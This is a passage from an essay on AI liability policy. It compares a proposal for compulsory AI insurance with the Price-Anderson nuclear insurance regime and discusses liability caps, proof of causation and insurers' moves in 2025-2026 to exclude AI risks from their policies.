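Trout's second reason for making insurance compulsory is that the developers that get furthest ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for that risk before anything goes wrong.

He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. The losses would be too large for one insurer, so insurers would form a pool, as they did for nuclear power. A pool with no competitors has good reason to fund safety research, inspect its customers and lobby for stricter rules, because no rival can benefit from that work for free. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers claims by the public, sends engineers to inspect plants. Another nuclear insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once got two senior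 executives dismissed by showing a utility's board and the NRC the warnings that managers had ignored.

This is the most persuasive part of the proposal, because an insurer with money at stake would have a reason to build the risk models that an AI authority needs. The second layer, funded by reactor owners, would be harder to copy because it relies on 95 reactors sharing the cost. If five developers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, and the accident might already have bankrupted the one responsible. Trout accepts that the government would have to cover losses too large to insure, and regards insurance as an addition to regulation.

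### The subsidy and the missing link

According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), critics call Price-Anderson an unjustified subsidy that distorts the energy market, while supporters reply that it compensates victims more reliably and quickly than ordinary lawsuits might. Trout answers the subsidy criticism for AI by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a liability cap set above the company's worth, combined with insurance, would leave victims better off.

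That is right, but a subsidy remains if the public pays for losses above the cap. Its size depends on how common very large losses are. With a minimum loss of $1 million and a cap of $16 billion, the part above the cap makes up about 0.5% of the average loss if the tail exponent is 1.5, and about a third if it is 1.1, which makes very large losses more common. Nobody knows the exponent for AI, so Congress could not tell whether a given cap provided a small subsidy or a very large one.

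Strict liability also leaves victims to prove that the developer's model caused their loss. Kierans and colleagues say nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse. But investigators can usually trace stolen nuclear material or a radioactive release to a plant, whereas a firm whose data criminals have encrypted may never learn which model the criminals used, if any.

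The usual standard of proof in civil cases, "more likely than not", makes this worse. In the earlier invented example, an AI model raised the number of successful attacks from 2 to 12 a year. Each victim could show a five-in-six chance that the attack would not have succeeded without the model, so all 12 might win and the developer would pay for two attacks too many. If the model had raised the number only from 2 to 3, each victim could show only a one-in-three chance. All three would lose, although the model had caused one of the attacks. A developer could therefore escape liability for a model that adds a modest amount to a very common crime.

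Legislators could shift the burden of proof to developers. In a Substack post on the nuclear precedent, aashishreddy suggests requiring enough transparency to reconstruct the chain of events and creating legal presumptions about causation. A developer would then have to show that its model was not involved. A company with full records of its service could try to do that, but the publisher of a freely downloadable model has no such records.

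### Insurers without a record of losses

Insurers began to separate AI from their ordinary policies in 2025. That November the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. But in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI product performs badly.

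Insurers can cover losses from a faulty chatbot much more easily than those from a catastrophe. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI supplier that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurance depends on only a few customers making claims at a time, and a fault in a model they all use would put them all at risk at once.

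Insurers would find AI risks hard to price because they lack data. In 2025 a nuclear site with one reactor paid an average annual premium of about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At that price, insurers would lose money if they paid the full amount more than about once every 450 years per site. They can judge that risk from decades of claims and inspections, and reactor designs change slowly. As aashishreddy points out, AI systems change quickly and there is no past rate of catastrophes to start from. Insurance contracts would also have to define the event they cover, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

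A premium may therefore reflect the risk less accurately than Trout hopes, at least at first. An insurer that cannot estimate a loss will charge extra for its uncertainty or refuse cover. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but Price-Anderson covers the public's claims instead. If an insurer excludes AI, victims have no comparable fund to claim from.
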